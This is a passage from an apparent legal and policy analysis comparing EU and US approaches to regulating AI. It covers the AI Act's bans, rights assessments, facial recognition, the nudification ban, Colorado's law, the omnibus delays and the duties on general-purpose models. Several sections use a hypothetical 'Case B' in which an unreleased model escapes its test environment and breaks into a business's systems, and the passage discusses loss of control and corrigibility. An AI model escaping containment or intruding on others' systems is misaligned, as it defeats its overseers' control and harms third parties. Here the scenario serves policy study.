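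The reply is sound in principle, but drug and aircraft law would not obviously have caught Case B. Those laws require permits for planned exposures, such as the first patient or the first flight, and a chemist can make a new compound without asking the drug regulator. The company in Case B did not plan to expose anyone and believed that nothing could get out of its test environment.

A closer model is the law on laboratory work with genetically modified microbes. In 1990, the EU adopted one directive on releasing modified organisms and another on containing modified microbes. The containment directive required laboratories to assess the danger of their work, use containment suited to that danger, notify the authorities before first using their premises, and report accidents. It was based on the treaty's environmental power because it did not regulate a product on sale, whereas the release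 directive was based on the internal market power that is now Article 114.

The treaties give the EU no equivalent power over computer laboratories. Anyone who wanted to require containment of AI models under Article 114 would have to argue that national rules on AI development were diverging, which is hard to show while member states have hardly any.

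## AI regulated to protect rights

Rights law applies when somebody interferes with a right that a particular person holds, whatever tool they use and whether or not they are selling anything. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute and allow no exceptions. Most allow interference that a law permits and that is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and the person affected can challenge it before a court or an authority. Constitutional rights mostly bind governments, so legislators have to write separate statutes, such as those on equal treatment and data protection, to protect people from companies.

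### Bans, assessments and complaints

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids uses that legislators thought no safeguard could make acceptable. These include scoring people on their social behaviour, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by scraping images from the internet, and inferring emotions at work or in schools. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025. They apply to organisations that use a system as well as to its supplier, and certifying a system does not exempt it.

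The Commission's 2021 proposal had a shorter list of bans. It required no assessment of a system's effects on rights, and gave people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The Council added a right to complain in 2022, and the Parliament asked for the assessment and both rights in 2023.

Article 27 requires the assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must write down whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve them. The Parliament's version would have covered almost every organisation using a high-risk system, and would have barred organisations from using a system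 if they could not find a way to reduce the risks. The 2026 omnibus made the duty lighter still by letting organisations reuse parts of the assessment they have already done under data protection law and requiring the AI Office to supply a template.

Article 77 of the AI Act originally let equality bodies, data protection authorities and others that enforce rights request a system's documentation. The omnibus makes them request it through the market surveillance authority, which inspects products and must get the documents from the company if it does not have them. The rights authorities keep any powers they have under other laws.

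Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act gives the complainant no right to sue an authority that does nothing, although the Parliament had asked for one. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can demand that the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 began to apply in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the article probably has little effect before then.

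### Facial recognition in public places

The longest fight over Article 5 was about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their features, usually their faces, with a database. Police can do this live or on recorded footage.

LIBE, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, opposed biometric mass surveillance by police before it had any role in the AI Act. In October 2021 the Parliament adopted a resolution, drafted in LIBE, that called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. Two months later LIBE became co-leader on the Act.

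| Use | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Ban, with exceptions for victims and missing children, imminent threats, and suspects in 32 categories of crime | Ban without exceptions | Ban, with similar exceptions; suspects in 16 categories of crime |
| Live identification by others in public places | No ban | Ban | No ban in the AI Act; data protection law restricts it |
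| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, except with a court's permission for a serious crime already committed | High-risk; police normally need permission within 48 hours |

In the June 2023 plenary, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried and failed to restore some exceptions to the ban on live identification. Governments also wanted the exceptions, and the Parliament gave way in the final trilogue, three days of talks that ended late on 8 December 2023.

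LIBE secured some of the protections it wanted. Police must normally get permission from a judge or an independent authority before using live identification, and in an emergency must ask for it within 24 hours. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. They must also do a rights assessment and register the system, though police systems are registered in a part of the database that the public cannot see. Police can use live identification only if their member state passes a law allowing it, so national parliaments can keep the ban complete. The final Act also kept the Parliament's bans on scraping faces and on reading emotions at work and in schools, but not its ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards.

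It is hard to say how much of this LIBE's co-leadership achieved, because the members of both committees voted together on one report and IMCO alone might have backed some of the same restrictions. The clearest losses all concern policing and border control, where interior ministries had most at stake. LIBE's mandate covers police cooperation as well as fundamental rights, but that did not help much against the governments in the Council.

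### The ban on "nudification" tools

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and users of the social network X began using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), researchers estimated at least 6,700 such images for 5 and 6 January. The Commission called the content "clearly illegal", but in March it confirmed in a letter to a member of the Parliament that EU law did not ban the AI systems that could make it.

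The omnibus amended the AI Act and was already before the Parliament and the Council, so it was a convenient place for a ban on nudification apps. The Commission had not proposed one. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported, while the groups were still arguing about the ban, that the lead members had not included one in their first draft either.

Sources credit different groups with the nudifier ban. In *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, Greens/EFA presents the ban as its own initiative and complains that "we had to push hard against Conservatives". In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas credits the Council with introducing the ban first, while the Parliament adopted a similar one at the same time. According to The Next Web, France and Spain championed the ban in the Council, and Germany and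 Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole law without it. The Next Web also reports that 57 members of the Parliament pressed for it. The Council added its ban on 10 March, and the main groups in the Parliament agreed on theirs the next day. The culture committee had asked for a ban a few days earlier.

The two lead committees voted on 18 March, and the European Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. The negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives 27 July as the day the regulation entered into force, less than seven months after the scandal. The ban has applied since 2 December. The biometric dispute, by comparison, took more than two and a half years from proposal to compromise.

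The final text forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

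The second route is unusual for the AI Act because it depends on what a system can do, not only on its maker's stated purpose. Legislators could use the same approach for other dangerous capabilities. But a recital in the amending regulation states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. The duty begins when a system goes on the market or into service. The legislators justified the ban with a rights argument but wrote most of it as product law. The regulation's legal basis is Article 114, the single market power, although its recitals describe the images as sexual violence.

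The two rapporteurs described the finished law differently. In the European Parliament's announcement of the final vote in June, IMCO's Arba Kokalari said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and promised less red tape. LIBE's Michael McNamara said the nudification apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". The difference fits their committees' mandates, but party may also explain it, since Kokalari belongs to the EPP and McNamara to the liberals. Digital rights groups did not think the ban on these apps made up for the rest of the law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

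### Intimate images and chatbots in Congress

The United States acted on intimate images first. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images without consent, including ones made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The law targets publishers and platforms, whereas the European ban also covers the AI tools used to make the images.

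The sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act wrote its new offence into the Communications Act of 1934. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where its lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, sits, and the House version went to Energy and Commerce. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles crimes and civil liberties, got the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The two bills cover almost the same victims and the same wrong, but they went to different committees because of the statutes and remedies their sponsors chose.

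The Senate Judiciary Committee took the lead on chatbots that endanger children with the GUARD Act. It approved the bill 22 to 0, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026), and Senator Hawley's office says bereaved parents watched the vote. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic co-sponsor, called the issue "a matter of life or death", according to his office's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The bill's criminal penalties would apply to companies that act knowingly or recklessly.

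Rights can also be a reason to oppose such a bill. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties groups thought the bill's language too broad. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues against the Commerce Committee's rival bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Ambrose (2026), writing for a think tank that is generally wary of technology regulation, counts nearly 100 state bills on the subject in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and worries that children will lose useful tools.

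In June the House passed its own package on children's online safety, still without the duty of care that senators wanted. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the duty of care as the main point of conflict. In mid-November, senators still hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass online safety legislation, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The GUARD Act is not law more than a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it.

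### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In 2024, Colorado passed the closest American equivalent to the AI Act's rules on hiring tools. The law would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", assess their systems every year and report problems to the state attorney general.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was meant to protect people from discrimination, never took effect. After the legislature postponed it to June 2026, xAI sued in April on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case with an equal protection argument, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). A company and the federal government were using constitutional rights to challenge an anti-discrimination law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. Governor Jared Polis, who had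 signed the 2024 law with reservations, signed a replacement on 14 May that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) sets out the changes.

The replacement drops the duty of care and, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC, the risk management programmes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares what remains to American credit reporting law. Employers must tell people that they use such a tool. If the tool materially influences a decision against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe its role, CFO Dive reports. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

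Colorado therefore dropped the requirement that companies prevent unfair decisions but still makes them explain their decisions. Explanations cost companies less, and companies have to respond only to people who have already lost something.

### Cases A and B

The rights frame exists for harms like Case A, the hiring tool that ranks women lower, but its coverage has gaps. Article 5 does not forbid the tool, though its ban on emotion recognition would apply if the tool inferred emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews. A city council hiring staff has to do the Article 27 assessment, but a private employer does not. From December 2027, both will have to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system, and a rejected woman will be able to ask for an explanation. In Colorado, she will be able to ask from January 2027.

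Her explanation will cover her own application. It probably won't show that the tool favoured men over equally qualified women, because that pattern appears only in the full list. An equality body could get the supplier's bias tests through Article 77 and combine them with her explanation. She may be able to win under ordinary discrimination law, but she needs an authority or a campaign group to find the evidence first.

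In Case B, an unreleased model escapes from a test and breaks into an unrelated business's computers. Companies have some rights, including to property, and Article 85 would let the business complain. But it would have to allege a breach of the AI Act, and the exemption for research and testing may mean there was none. Article 86 does not apply because nobody made a decision about anyone. Computer crime laws generally require intent, and nobody intended the break-in. If the model reached customers' personal data, EU data protection law would normally give the hacked business 72 hours to report the leak, so the clearest duty would fall on the victim.

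Even if a court awarded the business compensation, that would do nothing about the containment failure, which could have harmed anyone or no one. Before the model got out, no particular person could have claimed that it threatened their rights.

### Do nameable victims get laws sooner?

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick child they have heard about, but hardly react to a tax cut that will cause a few extra deaths in hospitals. Legislators might behave the same way. If so, they would probably impose legal duties to address harms with a present, identifiable victim sooner than harms that are spread thinly or lie in the future.

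The omnibus supports this. In one regulation, legislators added a ban to protect the women in the Grok images and postponed by sixteen months the duties that protect job applicants. Both groups exist now, but the women could see what someone had done to them, while few applicants know that a program ranked them. So victims probably have to be visible as well as alive today. Colorado's experience also suggests this.

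Cost is a rival explanation. Hardly any respectable company sells nudification apps, but many sell or buy hiring software, so the ban was cheap for industry and the high-risk rules were expensive. Lobbying could therefore have produced the same result even if the victims' visibility had no effect. One regulation is not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

Other evidence does not fit the claim well. Congress has not passed the GUARD Act, despite support from grieving parents and a unanimous committee. A risk can evidently also be regulated without a nameable victim. The AI Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which cover large and mostly future harms, began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before its duties on hiring tools will. In the biometric dispute, visible victims helped to weaken a protection, because the people who wanted exceptions could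 point to abducted children, while those who wanted a full ban were defending everyone who walks through a station.

My reading of these cases would be too neat if it made visibility a rule.

The claim holds best for narrow bans that cost industry little, and there is less to suggest that visible victims help with expensive duties.

### The right to life

The rights frame can extend beyond individual complaints, because human rights law also obliges governments to protect people. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as requiring governments to act against known dangers, including those that private parties create.

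The court's early test, from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), concerned a real and immediate risk to an identified person. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court went further and held that states must regulate dangerous industrial activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. The case arose from a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), on decades of toxic waste dumping near Naples, the court found that scientific uncertainty about the effect on a particular resident did not remove the duty to protect.

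This reasoning can extend to catastrophic AI risk. If a government knows that a company's model could help someone kill many people, or that such models escape their developers' control, it arguably has to set rules before anyone dies. The companies' own disclosures in 2026 make it harder for governments to claim they did not know. The argument does not depend on a sale, an intended purpose or a named victim, and it would suit LIBE.

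But the methane was a physical hazard that an expert had already measured, whereas estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary widely. The court also leaves governments a lot of freedom over how they protect people, so it might accept voluntary commitments or a weak reporting rule. It usually rules long after the event (eleven years, in the Istanbul case). The EU's own Charter also protects life but gives the EU no new powers, so the Parliament would still need another treaty article as the basis for a containment law. The right to life is a good reason for a government to regulate, but it specifies almost nothing about what developers must do.

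In the United States the argument has much less legal support. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from private violence. Congress may pass a law against catastrophic AI risk, but a federal court is unlikely to require it to.

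## AI treated as industrial policy

Industrial policy commits a government to helping companies succeed, whereas human rights law can oblige it to protect people from companies. Under industrial policy, the risks are therefore foreign rivals, complicated rules, and shortages of chips and electricity. Most of the duties fall on governments, while companies get money, exemptions or more time to comply.

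Companies that receive public money sometimes have to meet conditions, but these are usually meant to help the national economy, not to protect people whom AI might harm. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, the United States set aside about $39 billion in grants for building chip factories. Companies that accept a grant must promise not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

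### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report called *The Future of European Competitiveness*. Draghi attributed much of Europe's slow growth to its weakness in digital technology and noted that about 70% of foundation AI models since 2017 came from the United States. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also blamed expensive energy and fragmented markets, and asked for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year.

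The AI Act had been in force for less than six weeks when Draghi's report came out in September 2024. In January 2025 the Commission responded with a plan to cut companies' administrative burden by at least a quarter. On 11 February its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an effort to raise €200 billion for AI, and on the same day the Commission said it would withdraw its proposal on AI liability. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus two months later.

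The Parliament's industry committee, ITRE, commissioned *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before the omnibus. Graux, Garstka and colleagues concluded that most of the EU's digital rules were reasonable individually but that companies struggled to meet them all at once. For example, an organisation may have to assess the same system under both the AI Act and data protection law, with different procedures and supervisors. They thought this probably hurt small European firms more than multinationals, which can absorb the cost. They recommended joint guidance from regulators first and light amendments to the law later.

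ITRE then gave no opinion on the omnibus, which the internal market and civil liberties committees led. The competitiveness argument, which the Commission had already built into its proposal, therefore prevailed in the Parliament without help from the committee whose mandate fits it best. This supports the idea that a proposal's frame matters, but is evidence against committee mandates deciding which frame wins.

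### New dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus, entered into force six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The regulation's recitals say the rules were delayed because standards were missing, national authorities were late, and keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

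| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, under machinery law |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
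| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay, under which the high-risk duties would begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates in the table. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies can ask for another postponement on the same grounds.

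The legislators allowed less extra time for marking AI-generated content. The Commission wanted to give existing systems six extra months, the European Parliament wanted three, and the legislators settled on four.

### Products that already have their own laws

Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but could not agree on Annex I, the list of older product laws that overlap with the AI Act. Machine makers gained the most from the eventual compromise, which left their products to machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to that law by August 2028, including quality management, logging and incident reporting.

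The Commission will write the new rules as health and safety requirements, and it is unclear how much of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights they will keep.

Makers of medical devices, toys, lifts and boats stay under the AI Act for now. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission may limit AI Act duties in sectors where an older law has similar requirements on AI, but only if that law protects people equally well. It has to do so by delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can veto.

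The omnibus also extends relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees. It lets more companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them.

The change to staff training shows how industrial policy can move a duty from companies to governments. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to train their staff in AI, partly because it burdened small firms, and to have member states and the Commission encourage training instead. The Parliament's lead committees wanted companies to keep a softer duty, and largely got it. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure any particular level of it.

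### Too little relief or too much

The Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports complaints from both sides. The conservative ECR group abstained because it thought the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Two groups further to the right and the liberal group Renew, to which one of the two rapporteurs belongs, also thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left saw no reason to reopen the Act and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the ban on nudification apps.

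Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, wrote that the deal between the EU Parliament and Council gives industry weaker and much later duties. Koever writes for netzpolitik.org, a German news site that campaigns for digital rights. Raposo, a legal scholar, sees the AI Act's real problem as overregulation, which a delay does not solve.

The critics on the left have a point about the scope of the changes. Missing standards are a good reason for new dates, but not for weakening companies' duty to train their staff. Legislators justified that change with a more general argument about cost.

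### Two Senate hearings

American senators made a similar shift between two hearings about two years apart. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses were OpenAI's Sam Altman, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticising the industry. At the hearing, Altman suggested a licensing agency.

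On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". This time all four witnesses came from companies that sell AI or the computing power behind it. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), competition with China had become the dominant concern, and Altman said requiring approval before AI systems are released would be "disastrous". R Street, a free-market think tank that welcomed the shift, attributes Altman's new position partly to the change of president.

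According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, objected even to voluntary guidance, which he compared to Orwell, and called standards a "code word for regulation". The senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, spoke mostly about public funding for research. Other senators asked about independent audits and labelling AI-generated content, so competition with China was not the only concern.

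Party control explains the difference between these hearings better than committee jurisdiction does, although two different committees held them. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee until January 2025, and in 2024 it approved one bill for a federal institute to develop AI standards and another for a certification scheme. Neither became law before that Congress ended. When Cruz took over as chair, the committee's mandate stayed the same, but he opposed the kinds of rules it had approved a year earlier.

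### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Cruz published a bill that would let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that obstruct their AI products. The White House's science and technology office would run the scheme, and agencies would assess requests to waive their own rules. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* reports that a company would have to explain how a waiver would benefit customers, efficiency, jobs or innovation, list the foreseeable risks, and show that the benefits outweigh them. An agency that approved a request would have to specify how consumers would stay protected. Each waiver would last two years and be renewable up to a total of ten. Customers could still sue for damages.

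Companies in the scheme would have to report harmful incidents. Each year the science office would ask Congress to repeal or amend the rules that companies had shown they could safely do without, so a temporary waiver could lead to a permanent change in the law.

The sandbox in Cruz's bill would be unusually large. Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, a research group in Switzerland, said in Roll Call's *Cruz ‘sandbox’ plan for AI draws support, detractors* that most sandboxes run for six months to a year and that the bill would not limit the number of companies taking part. Under the EU's AI Act, a sandbox is mainly a place to develop and test a system under supervision before selling it, and companies cannot use one to suspend rules of their choice.

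NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, backed the SANDBOX Act because many regulations predate modern AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would treat Americans "as test subjects", and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that other businesses would still have to obey the rules. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also opposed it, saying the companies already did as they pleased. An industry lobbyist who liked the bill doubted that the science office had enough authority to run the scheme, and said developers cared more about state laws, which the bill would not touch. Cruz was separately pursuing a moratorium on those laws. The bill has not become law.

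### Electricity bills and frontier models

A country that wants more AI needs more data centres, and utilities may charge households for the power lines and generators those centres need. The Ratepayer Protection Act was meant to prevent this. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 in July 2026, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September, according to the vote tracker PolicyRisk.

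As KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* describes it, the bill would require state regulators to consider whether large electricity users should bear the extra cost of infrastructure. A state could reject the idea, and the bill itself would not order data centre companies to pay for anything. Congress used the same method in a 1978 energy statute, which the Supreme Court upheld four years later partly because the states did not have to adopt the federal standards.

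Even this duty met resistance. Roll Call's *GOP consensus elusive on timing, scope of data centers bill* (2026) lists the usual objections, including that the bill would help China and that voluntary promises were enough. More than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had signed a pledge to President Trump on data centre costs. Supporters defended the bill partly on industrial grounds. Committee chair Brett Guthrie said it would allow data centres "to be successful", and its Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans, spoke of the infrastructure needed to "beat Communist China". They had reason to fear a backlash, since a September poll found that 63% of adults opposed a new data centre in their community.

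The Senate blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly on 17 September. On 30 September a motion to take the bill up failed because it won 57 votes to 43 and needed 60. Democrats argued that the bill did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Guthrie's committee, had called in June for a moratorium on new data centres. Guthrie called the Senate vote "politics at its worst".

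In the same period, neither chamber held a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act or any other bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. One would expect this if members of Congress saw AI mainly as an industry to build, since expensive electricity, unlike a dangerous model, directly threatens the building programme.

But the two subjects also differ in other ways, any of which could explain why the ratepayer bill reached the floor. Voters see their electricity bills every month, the midterm elections were weeks away, the energy committee already had a familiar statutory method, and the bill would have cost the industry little. The bill failed, so the attention produced no legal obligation. Had it passed, the obligation would have fallen on state regulators, not AI companies.

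### Cases A and B

The omnibus postpones the duties for the hiring tool in Case A, which ranks women lower than equally qualified men, by sixteen months, and could exempt it for longer. A company that puts its tool on the market before the high-risk rules apply may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Some tools already on sale may therefore escape the rules well beyond December 2027. Software companies update their products often, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

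In the US, the SANDBOX Act might let the seller of an AI hiring tool avoid an agency's rules on hiring tests, though its waivers would apply only to regulations, not to the statute against sex discrimination. The seller would have little to report, because the bill's definitions of health and economic risks cover injury, illness and physical damage to a consumer's property, but not a biased ranking of applicants.

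In Case B, an unreleased model escapes from a test and breaks into a stranger's computers. Few rules applied to this case, so a government concerned with competitiveness would have few to lift and little reason to write new ones.

The regulatory sandbox is the most useful tool this approach offers. The omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office set one up for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Supervisors could watch a test and stop it if it became dangerous. But joining is voluntary, and a company that believes its test environment is sealed has little reason to apply.

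### The case for putting industry first

Defenders of this approach are right that compliance costs money, especially for small companies. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the price. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up. Spread over 100 sales, this adds €1,930–3,300 to each, but a start-up with three customers would have to recover at least €64,000 from each.

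This is a strong argument for treating small firms more gently, as the omnibus does, but a weaker one for delaying the rules for everyone, including multinationals. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect when Draghi measured the lag, so they cannot have caused it, although the prospect of them may have discouraged some investors.

Deploying AI quickly can also save lives. If a hospital gets a good cancer-detection program a year late, some patients it could have saved will die, and nobody will report their deaths as AI incidents. A company that has to certify its product before the standards exist may also spend a lot of money without making anyone safer. These are good reasons to delay the rules for medical software until regulators are ready. They apply less well to hiring tools, where a delay mostly saves companies money and the harm falls on rejected applicants.

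The defenders' most ambitious argument is that a country needs its own AI industry to be safe. Officials cannot easily inspect a laboratory abroad, and they need computing power and experts to test models. If the leading developers are in a country whose government doesn't care about safety, strict rules elsewhere will not protect anyone from their models. Draghi listed Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers as a security problem, and American supporters of data centres make a similar argument about China.

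Much of this argument is persuasive, but it mainly supports spending on chips, laboratories and skilled inspectors. It supports lifting safety duties only if they would make a country lose its lead and the country would use that lead to make AI safer. Bias tests on hiring software have almost no effect on the race with China. Containment rules for the most capable models might slow a leading developer slightly, but a model that escapes from a domestic laboratory endangers people nearby even if the country is ahead.

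## Catastrophic and loss-of-control risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models could cause a disaster, but the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include them. EU institutions added them gradually over the next two and a half years, and were mostly thinking about issues other than a model escaping human control.

### Four versions of the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. It did not cover a model without a particular purpose until a company built the model into a product such as a hiring tool, and the duties then fell on that company. The proposal's closest provision to a safeguard against loss of control was the "stop" button for high-risk systems.

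Governments in the Council noticed the gap first and treated it as a supply-chain problem. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on a large company's model cannot check training data it has never seen. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency (member states take turns chairing the Council) suggested not regulating general-purpose systems unless someone put them to a regulated use. The French presidency took the opposite approach in 2022. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 would have applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system that could serve a high-risk use. A provider could avoid this by ruling out all such uses in its instructions. The text, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, did not address mass casualties or loss of control of a model.

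The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 covered every "foundation model", its term for a model trained on broad data for many tasks, regardless of its use. Starting before development, developers would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts. They would also have had to achieve an appropriate level of "corrigibility", which to AI safety researchers means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The text did not define the word, so the drafters may only have meant that errors should be fixable. A new AI Office would have monitored large training runs.

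Neither position contained the scheme that passed. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency suggested stricter duties for only the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and asked instead for codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a national developer to consider, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The Commission then circulated a compromise with two tiers of models, codes of practice, and the term "systemic risk", which EU law already used for banks and very large online platforms. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a final round of more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe. The two lead committees approved it in February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions.

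| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Closest it comes to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | None until a model has a regulated use | "Stop" button for high-risk systems |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use | High-risk requirements, adapted later | Same |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Reduce foreseeable risks, involve outside experts, register the model | "Corrigibility" |
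| Deal of December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with a stricter tier above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all; risk assessment, incident reports and security for the stricter tier | A recital on "issues of control" |

### Where the wording on control came from

The AI Act's binding articles on general-purpose models do not mention loss of control. It appears only in Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law without creating duties. The recital lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

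Most of this list matches, often word for word, a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments endorsed on 30 October 2023. The phrase about control matches the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed two days later at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. The recital cites "international approaches" without naming them. Loss of control therefore entered the AI Act from meetings between governments held about five weeks before the deal on the Act, and no committee's mandate explains that route. This is one of the outcomes that would count against the theory of committee venues.

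Some members of the Parliament had taken up the subject earlier, in April 2023, when a dozen of them, including the rapporteurs Benifei and Tudorache, responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They found parts of the call alarmist, but promised rules for very powerful AI in the Act and asked for an international summit. However, neither lead committee had sought responsibility for the Act because of this subject, and the rapporteurs were appointed before ChatGPT appeared.

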